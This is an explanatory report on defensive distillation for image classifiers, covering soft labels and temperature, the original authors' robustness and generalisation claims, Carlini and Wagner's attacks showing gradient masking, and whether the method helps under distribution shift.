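# Does defensive distillation improve robustness to distribution shift?

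## What are distillation, adversarial examples and distribution shift?

Defensive distillation is a method of training neural networks for classification, which means assigning an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. One network learns from the probabilities that another network of the same design computed for each class. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed the method in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) to protect against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. They also argued that it would help a network "generalize better to samples outside of its training dataset".

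That second argument applies well beyond security. Deployed networks often receive data that differ as a whole from their training data. A classifier trained on photographs may receive sketches, and a translation system trained on medical leaflets may receive film subtitles. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift. They call an input out-of-domain if its kind, style or subject is absent from the training data.

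### Logits, softmax and temperature

A classifier first computes one score for each class. These scores, the logits, can be any numbers, positive or negative. A final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wrote the probability qᵢ of class i in terms of the logits z and a number T, the temperature:

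qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is normally 1. A higher T shrinks the differences between the logits before the exponential magnifies them, which makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a network given a picture of a car computes logits of 10 for "car", 6 for "garbage truck" and 2 for "carrot". At T = 1, the exponentials are about 22,026, 403 and 7.4. At T = 20, the logits become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the exponentials are about 1.65, 1.35 and 1.11. Dividing each exponential by the sum of the three at the same T gives the probabilities.

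| Class | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 10 | 0.982 | 0.402 |
| Garbage truck | 6 | 0.018 | 0.329 |
| Carrot | 2 | 0.0003 | 0.269 |

The order of the classes is the same at both temperatures, so changing T on a trained network never changes which class is most probable. As T grows without limit, every probability approaches 1/N, where N is the number of classes.

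### Distillation

Most classifiers learn from hard labels, which give each training image a single correct class. A soft label gives a probability for every class. In an example from *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an image's hard label is "cat", while its soft label, produced by a trained network, is 0.72 cat, 0.20 fox, 0.06 dog and 0.02 rabbit. The soft label also shows that this cat looks rather like a fox.

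Distillation trains one network, the student, on the soft labels of another, the teacher. Hinton and colleagues wanted to use it for compression. The most accurate system is often a very large network or an ensemble (several networks whose predictions are averaged), and both require too much computation to run for millions of users. They first train the large teacher as usual, then run it on a set of inputs at a high temperature to obtain soft labels. They then train a small student to reproduce those labels at the same high temperature, and set its temperature back to 1 for use.

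The student is trained to minimise the cross-entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ, where p is the label and q is the student's output. Only the correct class contributes to this sum when the label is hard, whereas every class contributes when it is soft. When the correct labels were available, Hinton and colleagues found it best to add a second cross-entropy term using those labels, computed at T = 1 and given a much lower weight. They multiplied the soft-label term by T² because its gradients shrink as 1/T², which would otherwise change the balance between the two terms as T varied.

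The high temperature matters because a good teacher nearly always gives one class a probability close to 1. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a teacher might give one image of a 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and give another image the reverse. The ratio of these probabilities shows which of the two digits each image resembles more, but at T = 1 the probabilities are so small that they have almost no influence on the loss. Raising T increases that influence. When T is large compared with the logits, and the logits average zero for each input, the gradient for class i is approximately (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(NT²), where z are the student's logits, v are the teacher's, and N is the number of classes. In that limit, distillation trains the student to match the teacher's logits.

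In their first experiment, a large network made 67 errors on the MNIST test set, and a smaller one trained alone made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft labels at T = 20. In a variant, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, but only 14 after they adjusted a single number, its bias for that class. However, the teacher had been trained on threes, and the test digits came from the same source as the training digits. The experiment therefore shows that distillation can transfer what the teacher has learned, but not how it affects performance on kinds of data new to both networks.

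Self-distillation takes away the size difference. Teacher and student share an architecture, that is, the same arrangement of layers and units, and the purpose is usually better accuracy. *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance* (2021) *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance* (2021) 

defines self-distillation in this way. Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, trained students identical in design to their teachers, on the correct labels and the teacher's outputs together, and did not raise the temperature. The students had lower error than their teachers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small colour photographs. Averaging several generations of students raised accuracy further, though *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) found that such an average does worse on CIFAR-10 than an average of networks trained independently from scratch. Defensive distillation is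 also a form of self-distillation, but at a high temperature and, in the words of Papernot and colleagues, for "resilience instead of compression".

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example". They took an image x that a network f classified correctly, chose a wrong class l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

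minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l

Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change, and the altered pixels must stay within the valid range. For every network and image tested, the search found a change that a person could hardly see. In one demonstration, the network classified a set of quite different altered pictures all as "ostrich".

The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 16 times larger, made the digits barely legible but only reduced accuracy to 51%.

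*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple account of the difference. A linear unit multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε moves every input in the direction of its weight's sign. The sum then grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With 10,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the sum moves by 10. If the signs of the changes are random, the contributions mostly cancel and the sum typically moves by about 0.1. In a deep network, the attacker finds the harmful direction from the gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel affects the network's error.

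An adversarial example is therefore a worst case within a small distance of a given input. A common measure of that distance is the max norm, ℓ∞, which is the largest change to any single pixel. The Euclidean norm, ℓ2, measures the overall length of the change, and ℓ0 counts the pixels that change.

### Distribution shift

A distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs and with which label. Under distribution shift, a model is trained on data from one distribution, p, and used on data from another, q. This can happen without an attacker, and the new inputs can be any distance from the training inputs.

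Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, separated two kinds of shift. They divided the features of an input into those that determine its label, such as the shape of a horse, and those that do not, such as the style of the picture or the colour of the background. Trouble comes from the second group. In a diversity shift, some of these features occur in only one of the two distributions. In a correlation shift, the features occur in both, but their link to the labels changes. Ye and colleagues measured the two as follows:

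D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over features z found in only one distribution

D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over features z found in both

Here p(y|z) is the probability of label y given feature z. Both measures run from 0 to 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either distribution.

The change from photographs to sketches is an example of diversity shift. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017) introduced PACS, a collection of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, all with the same seven classes: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. When a network is trained on the other three domains and tested on sketches, it has seen no line drawings during training. A sketched giraffe has the same label as a photographed one, but lacks its fur, colour and shading.

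The usual example of correlation shift is Colored MNIST, which *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random and every digit coloured red or green. According to *Fishr* (2021), a green digit has a 90% chance of belonging to the class 5–9 in one part of the training data, 80% in the other, and 10% at test time. A network that relies on shape alone can reach 75% accuracy both in training and at test time, while one that relies on colour alone scores 80% to 90% in training but only 10% at test time. The formulas give D_div = 0 and D_cor = 0.75 if colour is the only feature that shifts, both colours are equally common, and the two training parts are the same size.

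Real data often mix the two kinds of shift, sometimes invisibly. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Its variant ImageNet-V2 looks virtually the same to a person, yet networks trained on ImageNet do noticeably worse on it. Ye and colleagues estimated a non-trivial correlation shift between the two datasets.

### Two ways of measuring robustness

One measure of resistance to adversarial examples is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every allowed change up to a fixed size ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy. For CIFAR-10 under the max norm, it used ε = 8/255, which means each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. A leading entry from 2021 classified 92.23% of unaltered images correctly and 66.56% under attack.

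Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers run attacks and count an input as safe if none succeeds. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed on inputs that were counted as safe. A weak or badly tuned attack makes a fragile network look robust.

The other measure is the size of the smallest successful change. Papernot and colleagues defined robustness as the average of this size over inputs drawn from the distribution that the network is meant to model. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) connects the two measures with a curve that plots, for each ε, the share of inputs whose smallest successful change is larger than ε. Each point on the curve is the robust accuracy at that ε. The curves of two networks can cross, so which network is more robust may depend on ε. A network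 that resists changes spread over the whole image may also fail when an attacker heavily alters a few pixels. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore advises researchers to state exactly what the attacker may do, plot success against the size of the change, and report accuracy without any attack.

Researchers measure robustness to distribution shift by plain accuracy on data from a domain that was not used in training. With PACS, they train on three domains, test on the fourth, repeat this for each domain and average the four results. The average can hide large differences between domains. One method in *Frustratingly Simple Domain Generalization via Image Stylization* (2020) averaged 84.64%, but scored 96.29% on photographs and 78.90% on sketches. For this reason, *ShiftKD* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), which tested distillation methods under both kinds of shift, also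 reported accuracy in the worst environment. Colored MNIST has a fixed test set, because swapping it with a training set would undo the reversal of the colours.

Common image corruptions such as noise and blur fall between these cases. Like adversarial examples, they are small changes to familiar images, but they aren't chosen to fool a particular network. Croce and colleagues score them by average accuracy over corruption types and severities, so this report treats them as a mild distribution shift.

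The adversarial measure is the probability that f(x + δ) = y for every change δ no larger than ε, where the input x and its label y are drawn from p. The measure under shift is the probability that f(x) = y when x and y are drawn from q. Both equal ordinary test accuracy if ε is zero and q equals p. Otherwise, neither measure determines the other by definition. For example, a sketch of a horse differs from any photograph of one by much more than 8 steps per colour value, so it falls outside the small changes that the adversarial measure covers.

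Defensive distillation was designed to make networks more robust to adversarial examples, and the question is whether it also makes them more robust to distribution shift. A fair test compares the distilled network with one of the same architecture trained with hard labels on the same data, and measures the accuracy of both on a domain that neither was trained on. The test should also report their accuracy on data from the training domain, because a distilled network that is simply more accurate everywhere may do better on the new domain without being any less sensitive to the shift.

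## How does defensive distillation work, and what did its authors report?

Papernot and colleagues wanted a defence that would leave a network's architecture, speed and accuracy almost unchanged. They needed it to work only for inputs near the training data, because they argued that people can easily detect inputs very far from that data, making such inputs irrelevant to security. In a talk at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2016, they listed robustness "relatively close to the legitimate distribution" among their design goals.

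### The procedure

Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a teacher on the original images and hard labels, with the softmax at a high temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on the same training images, still at T, and record the probability it gives each class.
3. Train a student of the same architecture on the same images, also at T, with those probabilities as its labels.
4. Set the student's temperature to 1 and use it to classify new inputs.

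Defensive distillation trains the teacher at a high temperature from the start, whereas Hinton and colleagues trained theirs in the usual way and raised the temperature only afterwards. They also included the correct labels in the student's loss when they had them, but in defensive distillation the student learns only from the teacher's probabilities. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, wrote that the temperature is returned to T = 1 to make the predictions more confident.

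Training on hard labels pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1 and all the others towards 0, however ambiguous the image. Papernot and colleagues argued that this makes a network overconfident. An image of an 8, for example, may contain strokes typical of a 3. A teacher's soft label can reflect this resemblance, and the authors expected training on soft labels to stop the student from fitting individual images too closely.

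However, the loss itself gives the student no reason to differ from its teacher. For a teacher's output p and a student's output q, the cross-entropy splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the label, which the student cannot change. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p and is zero only when they are equal. Perfect training would therefore make the student reproduce the teacher's output on every training image, which a student with the teacher's exact weights would already do. The authors acknowledged this and attributed the student's different behaviour to imperfect optimisation and a finite training set.

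### Temperature and sensitivity

The authors explain the defence using the Jacobian, the table of derivatives ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ, which measure how fast the probability Fᵢ of class i changes with pixel j. Large entries help an attacker because a small change to the right pixel then has a large effect on the output.

To find these derivatives, write the softmax as Fᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T)/g, where g = Σₗ exp(zₗ/T) and the logits z depend on the input x. The quotient rule gives

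∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = [g · ∂exp(zᵢ/T)/∂xⱼ − exp(zᵢ/T) · ∂g/∂xⱼ] / g²

By the chain rule, the derivative of each exponential contains a factor 1/T:

∂exp(zₗ/T)/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · exp(zₗ/T) · ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ

Every term in the numerator has this factor, so it comes out in front:

∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T) · [exp(zᵢ/T)/g²] · Σₗ (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ) · exp(zₗ/T)

Since exp(zₗ/T)/g is the probability Fₗ, the same result has a shorter form:

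∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (Fᵢ/T) · Σₗ Fₗ · (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

The temperature T affects the Jacobian both through the factor 1/T and through the probabilities, which become more even as T rises. Papernot and colleagues concluded that, for fixed logits, raising T makes every entry of the Jacobian smaller. This is true once T is large compared with the differences between the logits, because the probabilities are then close to 1/N and the entries shrink in proportion to 1/T.

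This is not true at every temperature. The picture of a car has logits of 10 for "car", 6 for "garbage truck" and 2 for "carrot". If brightening one pixel lowers the "car" logit at a rate of 1, raises the "garbage truck" logit at the same rate and leaves "carrot" unchanged, the probability of "car" falls at a rate of 0.036 at T = 1, 0.109 at T = 2 and 0.019 at T = 20. At T = 1, the probability of "car" is so close to 1 that it hardly changes. Raising the temperature to 2 lowers that probability and triples the sensitivity.

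The larger difficulty is that the last step of the procedure returns T to 1, which removes the factor 1/T. The authors expected the low sensitivity to survive because they believed that training at a high temperature encodes it in the weights, which resetting T does not change. In their view, lowering T only sharpens the probabilities without changing their order. They called this an intuition and wrote that "further formal analysis is needed".

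The derivation holds the logits fixed, but Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that training makes the student's logits about T times larger, which offsets the division by T. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) proposed a variant that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout, and they again left a formal analysis to future work.

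### The experiments

Papernot and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a separate nine-layer network for each. Both networks had four convolutional layers, two pooling layers, two fully connected layers and a softmax layer, but the CIFAR-10 network had more units per layer. The researchers trained each network for 50 passes through the training set. Without distillation, the MNIST network classified 99.51% of test images correctly and the CIFAR-10 network 80.95%.

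The attack, which some of the same authors had developed earlier, tries to make the network output a particular wrong class, called the target. It computes the Jacobian, ranks the input features by how much changing them would favour the target, and sets the top-ranked ones to a fixed high value. A feature is one pixel in MNIST and one colour value of a pixel in CIFAR-10. The attack repeats these steps until the network outputs the target or the number of altered features passes 112. The authors attacked 100 test images from each dataset, once for each of the nine wrong classes, which made 900 attempts per network. The table shows the share that succeeded.

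| Distillation temperature | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89% | 95.89% |
| 1 | 92.78% | 91% |
| 2 | 87.67% | 82.23% |
| 5 | 67% | 24.67% |
| 10 | 47.56% | 6.78% |
| 20 | 18.23% | 1.34% |
| 30 | 13.23% | 1.44% |
| 40 | 9.34% | 0.45% |
| 50 | 6.23% | 1.45% |
| 100 | 5.11% | 0.45% |

On MNIST, 0.45% is four successes out of 900, so the small rises and falls above T = 20 mean little. The paper's CIFAR-10 figures are slightly inconsistent. Its text gives 16.76% at T = 20 and 89.9% without distillation, but neither difference affects the overall pattern.

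The rate levels off at high temperatures, and the authors linked this to the shape of the soft labels. The CIFAR-10 network's highest class probability averaged 0.72 at T = 1, 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40. With ten classes, equal probabilities would each be 0.1, so raising T further could hardly make the labels softer.

Papernot and McDaniel later repeated the MNIST experiment with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increases the loss. With changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack succeeded on 88.03% of the test images without distillation and on fewer than 1.5% with distillation at T = 100.

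#### Soft labels or high temperature?

Distillation at T = 1 had little effect on the attack. Its success rate fell by about five percentage points on MNIST and rose by about the same amount on CIFAR-10. The large reductions appeared only at higher temperatures. The authors' explanation relies on the information in soft labels, but the experiments changed the labels and the temperature together, so they don't separate the two effects.

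Papernot and colleagues compared distillation with label smoothing, another way of making soft labels. They gave the correct class a target of 0.9 and each wrong class 0.01, so the labels contained no information about which classes resemble one another. The attack succeeded 86.00% of the time against an MNIST network trained on these labels, compared with about 1% against the distilled network. They credited the difference to the teacher's information about the relations between classes. However, they didn't report results for a network trained at a high temperature on hard or smoothed labels, so the temperature could also explain the difference.

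Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, trained networks on hard labels without a teacher, at temperatures from 0.1 to 100, and tested them at T = 1. They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient in many small steps, and limited the change in each colour value to 8 out of 255. A standard 50-layer network trained at T = 1 on CIFAR-10 classified none of the attacked images correctly, while the same design trained at T = 100 classified 94.29% correctly.

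A high temperature alone can therefore make a network look highly resistant to a gradient attack. This resistance was specific to attacks that succeed with any wrong answer; the authors report that it did not extend to attacks aimed at a chosen class. This also limits the comparison with the 2015 experiments, in which the attack always aimed at a chosen class. Those experiments show that the complete procedure defeated that attack, but not that the soft labels were responsible.

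#### Accuracy, gradients and the size of the changes

Distillation had little effect on accuracy when the images had not been attacked. At a temperature of 20, accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10. Across all temperatures tested, the largest losses were about 1.3 percentage points on MNIST and 1.4 on CIFAR-10. Papernot and colleagues suggested that the gains on CIFAR-10 came from better generalisation. But a gain of 0.44 points is 44 more correct answers on 10,000 images, and two networks that differ only in their random starting weights can easily differ by that much.

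The authors also measured the average size of the gradients for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Without distillation, the average was above 0.001 for 4,763 images and below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8. With distillation at T = 100, it was above 0.001 for 172 images and below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908. They described this as a reduction by factors of more than 10³⁰ and took it as evidence that the network had become smoother.

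Dividing by T = 100 would make the gradients only 100 times smaller, so the factor 1/T cannot account for this result. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a second paper from 2016, Carlini and Wagner traced the tiny gradients to the student's very large logits. At T = 1, these logits push the softmax outputs so close to 0 and 1 that the gradients round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

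The authors also estimated how much of an image an attacker had to change. For each test image, they took the smallest share of features that the attack altered to reach any of the nine wrong classes, then averaged these shares over the test set. On MNIST, the average rose from 1.55% without distillation to 13.79% at T = 20, an increase of 790%. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.39% to 2.56% at T = 50, an increase of 556%.

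These figures are too high if the attack missed smaller changes. The MNIST figure of 13.79% is also just below the search limit of 112 pixels, which is 14.3% of an image's 784 pixels. Only 1.34% of attempts against the T = 20 network in the first experiment succeeded within that limit, so the MNIST figure may largely reflect where the search stopped.

Distillation also made the CIFAR-10 network more confident. The authors averaged the probability it gave to its answers, counting wrong answers as zero. This average rose from 71.85% at T = 1 to 81.06% at T = 20. The T = 20 network had an accuracy of 81.39%, so it must have given its correct answers an average probability of about 99.6%. The authors considered this an advantage, although they had recommended soft labels as a remedy for overconfidence. Soft labels discourage extreme probabilities during training, but returning to T = 1 afterward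 makes the probabilities extreme again.

### The stability argument

Papernot and colleagues also used learning theory to argue that distilled networks generalise well. They relied on a theorem that Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues had proved in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (2010). It concerns learning rules, which are procedures that turn a training set S of n examples into a classifier A(S). In the version that Papernot and colleagues used, a rule must meet two conditions. It must come close to the lowest possible average loss on its training set:

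L_S(A(S)) − L_S* ≤ ε(n)

Here L_S is the average loss on S, L_S* is the lowest average that any classifier of the permitted kind could reach, and ε(n) is a bound that shrinks to zero as n grows. The rule must also be stable, which means that replacing one training example hardly changes the loss on any example z:

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z)| ≤ ε(n)

S and S′ differ in one example, and ℓ is the loss on a single example. If a rule meets both conditions, its expected loss on new data approaches the lowest expected loss of any permitted classifier. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the excess over that minimum is, on average, at most the sum of the two bounds.

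To apply the theorem, Papernot and colleagues considered two teachers whose training sets differ in one example. At a suitably high temperature, both teachers give nearly even probabilities, so their soft labels for any image are similar. The authors inferred from this that defensive distillation is stable. They added that the student's training minimises its average loss, and concluded that the student generalises well.

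The inference fails because similar labels do not guarantee similar networks. Stability requires the two students to have nearly the same loss on every example, but training a deep network is a non-convex problem, so it can settle on different solutions even when the data are almost identical. A high temperature also hides large disagreements. At T = 100, a difference of 10 between two logits makes one probability only about 10% larger than the other. At T = 1, the temperature used at test time, the same difference makes it about 22,000 times larger.

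Stability is also easy to achieve if the labels contain almost no information. At an infinite temperature, every image has the same label, 1/N for each class, so replacing a training example changes nothing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues noted that a rule that always returns the same classifier generalises in their narrow sense, meaning that its average loss on the training set approaches its expected loss on new data. Such a classifier may still be useless. The theorem therefore requires a low training loss as well as stability, but the student's loss measures agreement with the teacher, whose labels may be wrong, instead of with the correct labels.

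Papernot and colleagues wrote that they "did not strictly prove" that a distilled network generalises better than an ordinary one, and explained that non-convex training makes this difficult to prove. Even if the theorem applied, it would show only that the distilled network generalises well, not that it generalises better than the same network trained on hard labels.

More recent theory has the same limitation. *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) gives an upper bound on the student's generalisation error in terms of the teacher's error and the divergence between the two training processes. Such a bound can show that a student will not do much worse than its teacher, but it cannot show that soft labels are better than hard ones.

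Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that the training examples are independent draws from an unknown distribution D, and they define the expected loss over the same D. Their guarantee holds for any D, but it does not cover distribution shift, where the test data come from a different distribution. *On Learnability, Complexity and Stability* (2013), a survey by Villa, Rosasco and Poggio, also treats the distribution as fixed. A stable rule trained on photographs should do well on more photographs from the same source, but the theorem gives no guarantee for sketches.

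### What "outside the training dataset" meant

Papernot and colleagues claimed more than the theorem covered. Besides their claim about samples outside the training dataset, they took the larger input changes needed for a successful attack as a sign of better generalisation "outside of their training manifold". The manifold here is the region of possible inputs that contains images like those in the training set.

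"Outside of its training dataset" can mean an unseen image from the same source, an attacked version of such an image, or an image from a different source. The authors tested only the first two. They measured accuracy on the standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, which come from the same collections as the training images. They also started from those test images when they ran the attacks and measured gradients and confidence. They did not test the digit network on digits from another collection, or the CIFAR-10 network on drawings of the same ten classes. All the evidence for better generalisation outside the manifold came from the attack described above.

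Xuan and colleagues came slightly closer to testing distribution shift by also evaluating their networks on images with common corruptions, although they studied high-temperature training without distillation. For the 50-layer network, raising the training temperature from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 46.47% to 50.67%. Accuracy on clean images rose almost as much, from 74.58% to 78.21%, so most of the gain may reflect a better classifier overall. A transformer, which is a different type of network, scored 75.5% on the corrupted images at both temperatures. It had already been trained on a much larger image collection.

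## Does defensive distillation make networks harder to attack?

Defensive distillation stops some attacks from finding adversarial examples, but it does not remove the examples. Carlini and Wagner showed this in July 2016, two months after the method was presented at the IEEE symposium. Their attack made a distilled MNIST network give a chosen wrong answer for 96.4% of images. The original paper reported 0.45% at the same temperature. The difference came from a numerical side effect of training at a high temperature.

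### Large logits and flat outputs

Training at a high temperature T makes the student's logits about T times larger, because training divides them by T and the gaps that remain must be as large as those in an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner checked this on MNIST by adding up the absolute values of the ten logits. The sum averaged 5.8 without distillation and 482 with distillation at T = 100, 83 times as large. At test time T is 1, so the logits are no longer scaled down and they saturate the softmax, pushing its outputs extremely close to 0 or 1.

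A one-dimensional example shows the effect on an attacker. With two classes, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function of the difference between the two logits:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Suppose the input is a single number x, and an ordinary network's logit difference is x. A network trained at T = 100 learns a difference of 100x. At T = 1, the ordinary network outputs σ(x) and the other outputs σ(100x). Both predict the first class when x is positive and the second when x is negative, so both have their decision boundary at x = 0.

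| x | σ(x) | Slope of σ(x) | σ(100x) | Slope of σ(100x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 0.502 | 0.25 | 0.731 | 19.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.249 | 0.99995 | 0.0045 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 1 − 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴² |

An attacker who starts at x = 1 must move the input by 1 to change either network's predicted class. The first network's slope of 0.197 shows which way to move. The second network's output rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the computed slope is zero and gives no direction. Researchers call this gradient masking because the same adversarial examples still exist, but the gradients no longer help the attacker find them.

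"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" took the tiny gradients on its test images as a sign that distillation had made the network smoother. In the example, the second curve is almost flat at x = 1 but 100 times steeper than the first at the boundary.

The two networks also choose the same class for every x, so they have the same accuracy on any data. Changing the scale of the logits therefore cannot by itself help under distribution shift. Distillation can help only if the student's decision boundaries differ from those of an ordinary network.

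The original CIFAR-10 results also show the saturation. The network distilled at T = 20 gave its correct answers an average probability of about 99.6%, compared with 87% to 90% for the network distilled at T = 1. These figures are calculated from a confidence score that leaves out the probabilities of wrong answers, so they don't measure whether either network was less sure when it was wrong.

### Attacks that allow for the scaling

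Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence on MNIST at T = 100 to find out why the original attack had failed. The original authors told them that the attack's gradients had been computed from the softmax output, where saturation makes them vanish. An earlier version of the attack avoids that problem by working from the logits, but it fails because it treats all changes in the logits as equally important, a flaw that larger logits make much worse. For example, raising the lowest logit from −100 to −90 leaves that class's probability at practically zero, while lowering the highest from 10 to 0 can change the answer.

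Carlini and Wagner corrected for the scale of the logits and made two smaller adjustments. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of images against the distilled network, changing an average of 36.4 pixels, or 4.7% of the image. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. The attack did better on the distilled network, but Carlini and Wagner warned that the comparison was not entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks. They concluded only that distillation had made the network no more secure.

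*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also by Carlini and Wagner, contains a better comparison. They designed three new attacks, one for each common measure of distance, and ran them on networks with and without distillation. All three attacks succeeded on every image for both kinds of network, so we compare how much they had to change the images. The table gives the average change needed to make a network assign an image to a randomly chosen wrong class, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

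| Dataset and measure | Without distillation | With distillation, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixels changed (ℓ0) | 16 | 19 |
| MNIST, overall length (ℓ2) | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| MNIST, largest change (ℓ∞) | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10, pixels changed (ℓ0) | 13 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, overall length (ℓ2) | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, largest change (ℓ∞) | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner wrote that distillation had added "almost no value". That is fair for the MNIST results, where the attack's changes grew by 12% to 25%. On CIFAR-10, two of the three measures rose by about 80%, which is more than their wording suggests. Still, a change of 0.023 is only about 6 steps on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. Part of the increase may come from the attack doing slightly worse on distilled networks.

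If a high temperature protected a network, adversarial examples should be further from the original inputs as T rises. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found practically no relationship between temperature and average ℓ2 distance (a correlation of −0.05). The older attack failed more often as the temperature rose over the same range, as it had in the 2015 experiments.

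They also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another trained for the same task, a property called transferability. The researchers made examples on an ordinary MNIST network and varied how strongly that network preferred the wrong class, measured as a margin between logits. Nearly all the examples fooled a second ordinary network at a margin of about 20. Fooling a distilled network required a larger margin, but every example succeeded at 40.

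These results also undermine the original argument about generalisation, which was based on the 2015 attack having to change more features. That attack used gradients that had mostly rounded to zero, so it could not measure how far away the nearest adversarial example was.

### Why the attacker's goal matters

Carlini and Wagner were puzzled that the fast gradient sign method still failed on distilled networks after they corrected for the scale of the logits. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, found that a version of this method aimed at a chosen class does succeed, at least on a network that only distinguishes two digits.

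Their explanation starts from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss L with respect to the logit of class i:

∂L/∂zᵢ = Pᵢ − yᵢ

Pᵢ is the network's probability for class i, and yᵢ is 1 for the class used as the label and 0 for the others. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong answer and so tries to increase the loss for the correct label. A saturated network gives the correct class a probability of almost exactly 1 and every other class almost exactly 0. Pᵢ − yᵢ is then almost 0 for every class, so the whole gradient vanishes.

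A targeted attack uses the chosen wrong class as the label. The difference between the predicted probability and the label is then 0 − 1 = −1 for that class and 1 − 0 = 1 for the correct one. The gradient stays large despite saturation, so even a simple attack can follow it. Katzir and Elovici saw this pattern in a network distilled at T = 30, whose logits were about 15 times larger than an ordinary network's. Similarly, the networks that Xuan and colleagues trained at high temperatures without a teacher resisted untargeted attacks but not targeted ones.

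The attack from the 2015 experiments failed even though it was targeted. According to Katzir and Elovici, it failed because each step also looks for a change that lowers the probability of the correct class, and the gradient it needs to find that change has vanished.

Katzir and Elovici call defensive distillation highly effective against untargeted attacks, but this is true only of attacks that follow the gradient, which distillation makes vanish. A successful targeted attack also produces a wrong answer, so a network vulnerable to targeted attacks has no real protection against an attacker who would accept any error.

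They also tested whether the teacher is necessary. They trained a single network on hard labels at a high temperature, returned T to 1 and compared it with a distilled network on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The two networks had similar accuracy and resistance to attack. The original experiments had not separated the effects of the soft labels and the temperature, but the apparent protection probably came from the temperature. The soft labels' information about similar classes, which the original authors had thought essential, seems to have contributed little.

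Adversarial training, the defence that has held up over time, produces networks that learn their task and still resist many targeted attacks. Katzir and Elovici therefore went too far in arguing that no defence can block targeted attacks without destroying a network's ability to learn. They reasoned that attacks and learning use the same gradients.

### The defenders' replies

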